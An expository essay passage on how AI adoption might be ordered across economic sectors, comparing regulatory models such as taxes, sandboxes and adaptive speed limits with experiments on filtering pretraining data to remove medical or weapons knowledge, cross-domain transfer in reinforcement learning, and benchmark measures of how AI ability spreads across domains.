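The dates are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that private damage is never smaller than the new technology's own output, and with these numbers even the least exposed firms wait 18 years. Software companies did not wait that long. Either the gains in coding arrived much faster than 0.6% a year, or firms there bear much less of the possible damage than the model allows. Both would bring adoption forward, and the second would also widen the gap between the firms' adoption dates and the planner's.

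### Faster growth and slower adoption

Surprisingly, if the new technology grows faster, the planner should often adopt it more slowly. In Acemoglu and Lensman's faster case, it grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%. The planner then starts earlier in the least harmful sectors, around year 9 rather than year 18, but delays adoption in B from year 24 to year 28 and in A from year 40 to year 54.

There are two reasons for this. First, the damage from a disaster is proportional to the technology's quality. Second, when growth is close to the discount rate, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it.

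The first reason matters a lot. In the *Online Appendix* (2024) to the published article, Acemoglu and Lensman replace growing damage with a fixed amount. Adoption becomes much faster, and faster growth then speeds it up further. They think growing damage is the more natural assumption for AI, because people fear misuse of its abilities. That seems right for cyberattacks but is less obvious for schooling, where the harm is limited. If a pupil already learns nothing from homework, better models can't make that loss any larger. Rapid improvement in AI is therefore a stronger reason to delay adoption in sectors where the potential damage keeps growing.

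The appendix also lets sectors differ in how easily they can switch back, which can matter more than the damage. With the slower-growth numbers, the planner adopts around year 12 in a sector with a damage of 2 and a 10% chance of getting stuck. A less harmful sector, with a damage of 1.5 but a 90% chance of getting stuck, waits until about year 31. Ranking domains by harm alone would put these two in the wrong order. The result also suggests a cheaper way to bring a domain forward, which is to preserve the old way of working. For example, a hospital that still trains staff to read scans without AI has a lower chance of getting stuck ($\eta$).

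### Why a uniform tax fails and a sandbox works

A government could try to correct firms' choices by taxing use of the new technology. If the tax in each sector equals the expected social loss minus the expected private loss, every firm makes the same choice as the planner. In year 21 the tax would be about 40% of output in sector A and 1.4% in sector B. To set it, the government needs detailed knowledge of the damage in each sector.

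A uniform tax $\tau$ needs much less knowledge, but it can't reverse the order. It lowers the threshold that firms face from $L$ to

$$L-\frac{(r-g_N)\,\tau}{m\lambda\eta\,Q_N},$$

and it does so by the same amount in every sector. Firms in A, with a private damage of 1.2, will always pass the lowered threshold before firms in B, with 1.4. Whatever the tax, A goes first or both go together.

If the two sectors are the same size, the government does best to tax both heavily until the threshold reaches their average damage of 2.75, around year 34, and then let both adopt. B then adopts ten years too late, and A still adopts nearly six years too early. A uniform tax restores the best outcome only if the sectors with higher social damage also have higher private damage, in which case they would adopt in the right order even without the tax.

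Acemoglu and Lensman propose a *regulatory sandbox*, in which sectors whose social damage is below a cutoff may adopt at any time and the others must wait until a set date. The term usually means a supervised exemption from the rules for people trying something out. With a cutoff of 2 and a date just before year 40, firms in sector B adopt around year 23, and firms in sector A adopt as soon as the ban ends.

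| Policy | Sector A adopts | Sector B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 21 | Year 23 |
| Best uniform tax | Year 34 | Year 34 |
| Sandbox | Year 40 | Year 23 |
| Planner's choice | Year 40 | Year 24 |

Adding a small uniform tax would deal with the remaining year in B. Acemoglu and Lensman also prove that if sectors differ only in their damages, and firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, some sandbox always improves on leaving firms alone. This is because when firms in a harmful sector first want to adopt, adoption there still does more harm than good, so a short ban gives up no net benefit.

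This is the clearest theoretical support for choosing an order rather than a speed.

### Learning without use

In the model, the probability people assign to a disaster falls at the same rate whether everybody uses the new technology or nobody does. In the example, it drops from 20% to about 9% over 18 years in which no firm adopts, and it is hard to see what people would have learned from. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is fully in use, and they name learning through early adoption as a subject for later work.

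The example changes a lot if nobody learns anything until somebody adopts. The belief then stays at 20%, and if we ignore what a trial might reveal, the planner would adopt in B only around year 70 and never in A. But the planner would want to try the technology somewhere just to learn from it, which is a new reason for some sectors to go first.

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, builds a model in which people learn about harm only through use. Two designs of a general-purpose technology compete, and either may turn out to be harmful. If a share $I$ of sectors uses a design for one period and no harm appears, the belief that it is harmful falls from $m$ to

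$$\frac{m(1-I)}{m(1-I)+(1-m)}.$$

Starting from 20%, use in half of the sectors brings the belief down to 11%. With no use it stays at 20%.

Gans's conclusions go against the sandbox. Early bans can have serious drawbacks, partly because they stop people from learning. It can even make sense to put more research into the leading design, in the hope that its benefits will come to outweigh its harm. In many cases Gans prefers liability, which makes firms pay after harm occurs. Firms then take the risk into account beforehand, and no regulator has to rank the sectors.

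How far this applies to AI depends on how harm grows as the technology improves. In the main version of Gans's model, harm doesn't grow with the technology's quality, so the benefits of a good enough technology can come to exceed it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, improvements in quality can never bring the benefits above the harm. Liability also works less well when harms are very large. In sector A, the yearly damage is four times the sector's output, which is more than any firm there could pay.

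A sandbox and learning by use may be more compatible than either model implies. Sectors that adopt AI first can serve as the experiment for those that adopt it later, provided that the lessons carry over. If an AI system invents legal citations, we can probably learn something from that about its medical references. But we would learn little from years of harmless use in translation about whether terrorists could use the same model to design a virus.

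### One government that knows the harms

The example assumes a single planner for the whole economy, but a real country that keeps AI out of sector A gives up extra output worth about 12% of the sector's production in year 21 and 21% by year 40, while firms abroad may adopt at once. If the damage stays within the country that adopts, waiting can still be worthwhile, and other countries may later wish they had waited too. If the damage crosses borders, as it would with an engineered virus, the country that waits loses the output and still suffers much of the harm. National sandboxes therefore make most sense for local harms, such as damage to schooling.

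The regulator also has to know which sectors are harmful. A rough estimate of the damage is enough to sort them in the sandbox, because any cutoff between 1.5 and 4 separates A from B. Setting the release date takes more precision, but not a great deal. If the true damage in A is 3 rather than 4, the right date moves to about year 35, and if it is 5, to about year 43.

Getting the ranking wrong is much worse. If the regulator wrongly believes that B is the dangerous sector, firms in A adopt in year 21, as they would have anyway, while B waits until year 40 for no benefit. The country would have done better with no policy. Such mistakes are easy to imagine, because firms in a harmful sector have reason to play down the damage.

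The sandbox also requires regulators to keep sectors separate. The same AI model may draft both marketing copy and political disinformation, so regulators have to restrict particular uses instead of whole sectors, which will be harder to check.

Another limit is that the sandbox can only delay adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that firms never bear more than the full social damage they cause and keep all of the output they produce, so no firm adopts too slowly. But a hospital may take the blame for a wrong AI diagnosis and receive little of the benefit from a correct one. Such a hospital will wait too long, and delaying other sectors won't make it adopt sooner. Getting medicine to adopt AI earlier would take a subsidy or a change in liability, neither of which the model covers.

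### Adaptive speed limits

A sandbox treats each sector as either open or closed. In practice, a technology can spread step by step, and people learn both from each step and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines "learning by doing", which risks irreversibly scaling up something dangerous, and "learning by waiting", which delays the benefits, in one model.

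In one model, a firm decides each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator.

An *adaptive speed limit* is a cap on how far the technology may have spread by each date. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays within the cap, which it may not exceed. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the firm and had only its own information, and adjusts it as the evidence changes.

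To see why this works, suppose that an expansion brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is good and a loss of 1 if it is bad. Society should expand if the probability that it is bad is below one half. The firm receives the whole gain but bears only half the loss, so it wants to expand at any probability below two-thirds. If the firm stops short of the cap, it must have seen evidence that puts the probability at two-thirds or more, and society would want to stop too. The regulator therefore needs to limit only how far the firm expands, and can let it stop earlier if it chooses. This example leaves out the value of waiting for more information, which complicates the proof but doesn't change the conclusion.

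Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee over everything the firm might know and every degree of risk-seeking their model allows. The regulator does at least as well as if it ran the firm itself. The regulator also doesn't need to estimate how much harm the firm ignores, though it would need that estimate to set Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes.

The second theorem concerns whether a regulator will keep to the rule it announces. The regulator may later prefer a different rule, and firms that expect this will act on it. When the technology can take only finitely many levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule, among those that provide the full guarantee, that the regulator never has reason to abandon. For example, a charge that falls as the firm nears the cap gives a cautious firm an incentive to keep expanding. The regulator would later do better to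 remove that incentive so that a firm that sees bad news can stop early.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can also include the time people spend building protection. In this version, a bad technology becomes good at some rate as people develop safety measures, vaccines or laws, and they assume that this is harder once the technology operates on a larger scale. A speed limit then serves the purpose described in the strategic arguments, because it gives people time to develop these protections before the danger spreads.

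Koh and Sanguanmoo study one technology, with no sectors. A government could set an order by giving each domain its own cap, lower in policing than in translation. The theorems don't cover this case, and the best cap for each domain would depend on all the others, because what happens in one domain can change what people believe about another. The theorems also don't cover an overcautious firm, such as the hospital above, because a cap can't make it adopt faster.

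Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They leave it to democratic debate to decide where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### Steering towards work

All of these models account for harm and output, but not for who receives the output. An order of adoption that keeps society safe could still leave most workers poorer. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask which innovations a government should favour if it cares about workers, and when it would do better to leave innovation unsteered and redistribute the gains.

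If a government could move money between people at no cost, it should never steer. It would choose whichever technology produces the most and then compensate the losers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) makes this case for AI. Total output rises, so with enough redistribution every kind of worker can gain, and taxes on wages do no damage to the economy if people work the same hours regardless. The conclusion depends on that last condition, which is also its weakness, because real taxes change behaviour. Benefit systems also cost money to run, and voters may refuse the transfers.

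Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology is worth more when the safety net is less efficient. In a hypothetical example, technology X gives owners 70 and workers 50, while technology Y gives owners 50 and workers 60, so Y produces 10 less in total. If 60% of any transfer is wasted, raising workers from 50 to 60 under X would cost owners 25, whereas choosing Y would cost them 20, so steering is cheaper. If only 40% is wasted, the transfer would cost owners about 17, so redistribution is cheaper.

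As AI makes labour less valuable, the case for steering gets stronger at first, because an extra dollar means more to a worker whose wage has fallen. Beyond a critical threshold the case weakens, because there is little wage left to raise. Suppose X now gives owners 110 and workers 10, while Y gives owners 98 and workers 12. Choosing Y costs owners 12 to give workers 2. A transfer that gives workers the same 2 would cost owners 5, even if 60% of the money were wasted. Past the threshold, Korinek and Stiglitz would put more effort into redistribution and steer innovation towards human well-being rather than labour productivity.

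Their 2021 version covers sectors in more detail. When a sector gets more productive, its prices fall, and the effect on jobs depends on how much more people then buy. Suppose AI doubles what each worker produces and halves the price. If demand is inelastic and purchases grow by only 41%, the sector needs 29% fewer workers. If purchases grow by 183%, it needs 41% more. A government that cares about workers would therefore bring AI early to sectors where people want much more than they can now afford. It would also favour goods on which poorer people spend a large share of their income, because lower prices help them even if their wages don't rise.

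The type of tool matters as well as the sector. Korinek and Stiglitz contrast navigation systems, which let people with little local knowledge work as drivers, with autonomous vehicles, which may replace drivers. A government that cares about jobs might want one kind of transport AI early and the other late, so an instruction like "transport before medicine" is too coarse.

Firms won't necessarily make this choice on their own. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when workers have bargaining power, firms favour innovations that make workers easier to replace, even at some loss of efficiency. Tax systems strengthen this incentive by taxing labour more heavily than capital. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, a plain-language account for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests lowering taxes on labour, possibly taxing technologies that only replace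 workers, and checking the likely job effects of publicly funded research. Historical evidence is needed to judge whether, and how strongly, inventors respond to such incentives.

Korinek would steer now while building institutions for later, such as a "Seed Universal Income" that starts small and grows with non-labour income. This makes sense if the threshold is some way off, but nobody knows where it lies, and the abstract result gives no date. The threshold may also differ between countries. A country that can transfer money to its citizens cheaply has less reason to hold back automation than one that can't, so two sensible governments with the same technology might choose different orders of adoption.

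## Training experiments that remove or add abilities in one domain

Developers choose the data and tasks used to train an AI model. If those choices can make the model strong in medicine and weak in bioweapons, a developer can set part of the order in which AI transforms domains before any regulator sees the model. The economic models leave out this earlier choice, treating AI as a technology that improves on its own while governments decide which sectors may use it.

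A model's *capability profile* is how able it is in each domain compared with other domains. The cleanest way to find out how far a developer can shape this profile is to compare models that differ only in their training data.

Language models learn in two phases. In *pretraining*, a model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In *post-training*, the developer trains it further on worked examples or exercises. The experiments that remove an ability mostly change the pretraining text, while those that add one mostly change the exercises.

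### Removing medicine but keeping biology

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models with knowledge of biology but not medicine. The long-run aim is to keep dangerous abilities out of a model, but the models in the study were too small to have any, so medicine served as a stand-in. Keeping that knowledge of biology is a hard test because a careless filter for medicine would damage biology first. The models had from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were all trained on educational web pages.

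The researchers compared two kinds of filter. A document filter deletes every page that counts as medical, while a token filter removes only the medical words and phrases. Medical text often appears in pages about something else. A page on genetically modified crops may contain two sentences about hepatitis vaccines, and a document filter must either delete the whole page or keep those sentences. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

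Because billions of tokens are too many to label by hand, Rathi and Radford took internal features of an existing language model that respond to medical content, used them to label a sample of text, and trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the rest. They then tried two versions of the token filter. Neither version trained the model to predict medical tokens. The first left those tokens in the model's input, while the second, called removal, replaced them with a placeholder.

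In experiments with models of 521 million parameters, the share of text that each filter removed ranged from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently did less damage to ability in biology.

On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the largest filtered models did about as well as guessing. Token filtering lowered their scores slightly in biology but not noticeably in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. When asked common health questions, they wrote things like "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". An Anthropic model graded these answers as far less correct than the unfiltered model's. The paper gives the difference as a factor of 10 in one place and up to 20 in another.

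### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Token removal slowed the largest model's learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. This *compute slowdown* is measured in training compute, not time.

It starts from the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Suppose a filtered model trained with computing power $C_f$ ends up with a certain loss on medical articles. Let $C_b$ be the computing power with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. Then

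$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with 1/7,000 of the training computation. When a developer balances model size against the amount of text, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so a 7,000-fold reduction corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. The 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal thus predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

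The figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending a fitted line down to 22 million parameters, although the smallest model in the main series had 61 million. It is safer to read the figure as "thousands".

The slowdown also doesn't measure how long a developer would need to restore a model's medical ability, since the developer can put the medical text back. Rathi and Radford suggest using this to offer the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one.

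Both filters became more effective as the models grew, which is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to shape bigger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a lot from the few examples the filter misses. In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering only towards the end of training worked far less well than filtering throughout. Labelling errors also sharply weakened the filter. A developer could partly make up for them by deleting more text and training a larger model, but this would somewhat weaken the model's other knowledge.

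### Removing hazardous knowledge

Two studies from August 2025 used document filters to target hazardous knowledge itself. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version, used in the last phase of training, sent such documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

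O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so they dropped the ones that other models could answer from the choices alone. On the rest, the strong filter lowered the score from 42.97% to 35.37%, while guessing would give 25%. In a harder format that doesn't show the choices side by side, the score fell from 36.34% to 24.44%, which is about chance.

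The average on four general tests fell slightly, from 56.05% to 55.53%. With the gentler filter, it rose to 57.88%, but most of that rise came from a single reading test, so it probably doesn't mean filtering makes models better. Even the most expensive filter added less than 1% to the cost of training. The filtered models were also more robust than models with safeguards added after training.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch for *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. One model in each pair learned from unfiltered text, and the other from the same number of documents without harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the accuracy above chance. Scores in general knowledge, natural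 science, code and prose did not drop significantly, while the results in mathematics were noisier.

By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed about 42% of the above-chance score on their multiple-choice questions. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ. Anthropic describes its model only as medium-sized, and the model scored just 33.7% before filtering, which left little for the filter to remove.

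A filter can also do well in tests and still fail to remove an ability, so a developer apparently has to train a model to find out whether its filter works. Chen and colleagues first tested their classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. The best classifier was too expensive to run on all the pretraining text, so they used it only to check what a cheaper one had flagged. Models trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text.

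All three studies remove factual knowledge, which may be easier to remove than other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with filtering out toxic language, which has not reliably made models safer. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can learn from almost any text. If they are right, a developer could limit a model's ability in virology far more easily than its ability to persuade, because people try to persuade each other in nearly every kind of text.

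### Whether practice in one domain carries over

Adding an ability usually involves *reinforcement learning*. The model tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because their answers are easy to check automatically. A developer who hopes that progress in mathematics will eventually help medicine needs the gains to spread, but that spread would defeat an attempt to advance only one domain.

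Early results suggested that abilities trained in one domain spread to others. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning on mathematics improved a wide range of other abilities, while training a model to imitate worked solutions helped much less. It also notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 became very good at creative writing, although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning problems.

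An experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, October 2026) makes this look less dependable. They gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to two models, Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). The table shows each model's percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
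| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 | 25.2 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Healthcare exam (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

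Both models improved at mathematics, but in other domains they often changed in opposite directions. Qwen got better at science and worse at using tools, while Gemma got worse at science and better at using tools, so testing only one model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

Scores on the healthcare exam hardly changed in either model. This is weak evidence that mathematics training doesn't help with medicine, because the test only checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability, without letting it reason first. But the result doesn't support the hope that models will improve at medicine as a by-product of mathematics training.

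Imitation made the models' abilities much more uneven. After Qwen learned from 40,000 worked solutions, its competition score rose to 48.7%, nearly twice what reinforcement learning achieved. Its programming score fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, and its tool-use score from 30.9% to 4.1%. Some of the drop probably reflects the form of the answers rather than lost ability. Both imitation-trained models scored exactly zero on one science test, and it seems more likely that their answers ran too long or the grader couldn't read them than that the models forgot the science. Still, a developer who wanted a model that does mathematics and little else could get close this way.

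Results from other models are just as mixed. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. In the same study, training on code made one model so rigid about format that its answers to other kinds of question were hard to extract. *ROSS* (2026) reports more favourable results for a larger model, with 35 billion parameters, that had already had some reinforcement learning. Further training on mathematics alone improved every score the team measured in coding and instruction following. Further training on code alone left mathematics scores about the same, with one competition score falling by 1.77 points and two others rising by 1.61 and 2.70.

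Some of the transfer between domains is surprising. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on games remained poor at them but improved by 21.8% in algebra. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports the effect in its title and looks for an explanation in structure shared by tasks in different domains. If training on office work can improve coding, a developer can't assume that training in one domain won't affect others.

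### Domains that need their own data

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) made the fullest comparison of domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and table reading. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time, and tested each model in all six.

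The model improved at mathematics, code and science even when it was trained on other domains, but it improved much at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on data from those domains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining text is full of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training brings out abilities the model already has, whereas it has to learn the other three. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the model trained on all six domains scored 39.4%, while three other models with 7 billion parameters, trained mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less.

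*When Domains Interact* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A model reached about 97% on logic problems only when it was trained on logic, while models trained on other subjects mostly levelled off near 30%. The order of training also mattered, as a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one that stopped after science.

The studies conflict on how much training in other domains improves mathematics. In the six-domain comparison, mathematics was among the easiest subjects to improve this way. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates how well a trained model is guaranteed to do in another domain, found it the hardest. In that paper, training in mathematics helped every other domain, by as much as 25.9 points in general reasoning, but training in other domains did little for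 mathematics, and practice in writing database queries lowered mathematics performance by 4 points. Test difficulty may explain part of the conflict, since Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that easy mathematics tests gained far more from outside training than hard ones.

The difficulty of training problems in one domain also affects abilities in others. Training a model only on harder mathematics problems, rather than the full range, raised its score on a competition test from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered its score on a basic coding test from 82.3% to 73.1%.

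Domains without checkable answers need a different kind of feedback. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares automatic checkers with *reward models*, which score the quality of an answer. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with a checker. When models were trained with a checker, their open-ended writing soon stopped improving, whatever they practised on. The experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and didn't include long tasks. But much of teaching, law and patient care is open-ended, so progress there may depend on how well people can build systems that judge the quality of the work.

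The six-domain study also found that a model trained on all six domains together did about as well in each as a model that had specialised in it, and sometimes better. Bringing a neglected domain forward therefore needn't mean giving up another, although the combined model had six times as many examples in total. Good exercises are scarce, however. Cheng, Hao and colleagues started with 232,000 science questions and had 3,600 left after removing duplicates and unsuitable items, taking a sample and filtering for difficulty. They kept 54,400 mathematics questions.

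### Why the same training can help or hurt

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for the uneven results. In their account, a model facing a problem first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning mostly changes how often it picks each one. In an idealised version of this process, the chance of picking a strategy that works on a new task becomes

$$\frac{P(\text{favoured and works})}{P(\text{favoured})},$$

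where "favoured" means that the training problems reward the strategy most, and both probabilities are those of the model before training.

Suppose a model uses algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% of the time and a diagram 20% of the time. If mathematics training eliminates its use of diagrams and keeps the other two methods in the same proportion, its chance of choosing the right method rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8) on a new task that only search can solve, and falls from 20% to zero on one that needs a diagram. The same exercises can therefore have different effects on models that start with different habits.

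Qwen's solutions fit this account fairly well. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after mathematics training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question, so the training may also have taught it new strategies.

In these experiments, training most often made a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but lowered the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. Such a model has become more reliable at things it could already do, which helps people who want to use it but doesn't add to what AI can do in the domain. The exceptions were mainly tasks where the original model almost always failed. On one planning task, training raised Qwen's first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its score over 1,024 attempts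 from 34% to 51%.

### How much control this gives a developer

Removing knowledge is easier to demonstrate than advancing a skill. The filtered models failed medical exams, which is enough to show that the filtering worked. A developer who wants AI to transform medicine early needs much stronger evidence, because a higher exam score falls far short of showing that a model can make a useful diagnosis or develop a new drug. None of these experiments made a model better at medicine while limiting its abilities in other domains.

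The models are also small. The largest model of publicly known size in the filtering studies had 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest in the training studies had 35 billion. The trend in Rathi and Radford's series suggests that filtering would work at least as well in larger models, but testing this would require training one.

Developers have the most difficulty separating abilities in related fields. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly weakened biology, and Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly damages chemistry and biology. AI research may be even harder to separate from other fields, and that separation matters most for the strategic arguments. AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, which developers can train most easily and which other training often improves too. A laboratory that trains its model on mathematics to improve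 its physics may unintentionally speed up AI research. Filtering out papers on machine learning would remove some knowledge but leave the model's programming ability.

Finally, one developer's filter doesn't affect other developers' models. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models anyone can download trailed the leading closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. If every leading company filtered out some hazardous knowledge and the makers of downloadable models did not, the filter would delay the related ability by about that long, which could still be enough time to finish a defence.

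## Measurements of how AI ability and use spread across domains

The models developers release mostly don't have very different strengths, even if developers can make a model strong in one domain and weak in another. A model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at coding and science questions too.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked how far 17 benchmarks (standard tests) agree in the way they rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median over all pairs was 0.73. For pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, it was 0.79, and for pairs from different categories it was still 0.68. (Epoch's notes on method count 15 benchmarks and swap the last two medians, apparently by mistake.)

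### One ability or many

Principal component analysis takes a table of models' scores on many tests and finds the weighted sum of those scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one component captures about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores. The benchmarks that dominate this component all have positive weights, so it works like a score for general ability. A second component is only borderline significant. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weight to some vision tests and to very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude,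 and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

Epoch offers two interpretations of the dominant first component, and both would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can only raise that ability and get better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are distinct and must be developed separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

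In the deep world, nobody can advance AI's ability in medicine, for example, without advancing its ability in every other domain, so the order of transformations has to be chosen at the stages of availability and change. In the contingent world, developers could choose an order at the stage of ability, but so far they have chosen to improve AI in every domain at once.

Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The training experiments suggest a mixture, since some skills improved with training in other domains and others needed data from their own domain.

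The correlations also look stronger than they are because they compare models released years apart. Suppose there are three generations of three models each, and every model beats all the models from earlier generations at both coding and biology, but within each generation the coding and biology rankings are exactly reversed. The rank correlation across all nine models is still 0.80. Epoch's data on one benchmark have this problem, since they cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025.

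*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reduces this distortion by comparing models only with others from the same period. On four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.90 in the first period to 0.43 in the last.

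Four models are too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer says. The newer models also scored close to full marks on some of these tests, where small differences are probably noise, and the share had started to fall before reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Still, the larger of the two drops came with those models, which developers train specially for reasoning, and this is roughly what we would expect on the contingent reading. Krakauer adds that scores could rise together without a shared ability because developers train on overlapping text from the internet and optimise for the same well-known benchmarks.

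### How far apart the domains are

Correlations compare models with each other, so they can't show whether the best model is much better in one domain than in another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a measure that can. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR fits the curve

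$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine existing benchmarks. On software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR had to measure differently, took about 20 months to double.

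When domains improve exponentially at the same rate, a large gap in ability can mean a short delay. If ability doubles every four months, a domain that is 50-fold behind needs between five and six doublings, or about two years, to reach the leader's current level. A difference in the rate matters more. If one domain doubles every 4 months and another every 20, the first doubles 12 more times in five years, which widens the ratio between them about 4,000-fold.

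AI's ability to use computers has since improved roughly as METR's trend implied. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, reports that people completed 72.36% of the tasks on the original version of OSWorld, one of the benchmarks METR used, while the best early model completed 12.24%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86% by August 2026, but on a revised version, so the comparison with people is rough. The benchmark's makers have moved on to OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI.

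The best measured time horizons in software have also grown, exceeding ten hours by 2026, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of how AI agents might extend to robots. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so nobody can say exactly how far ahead software is today.

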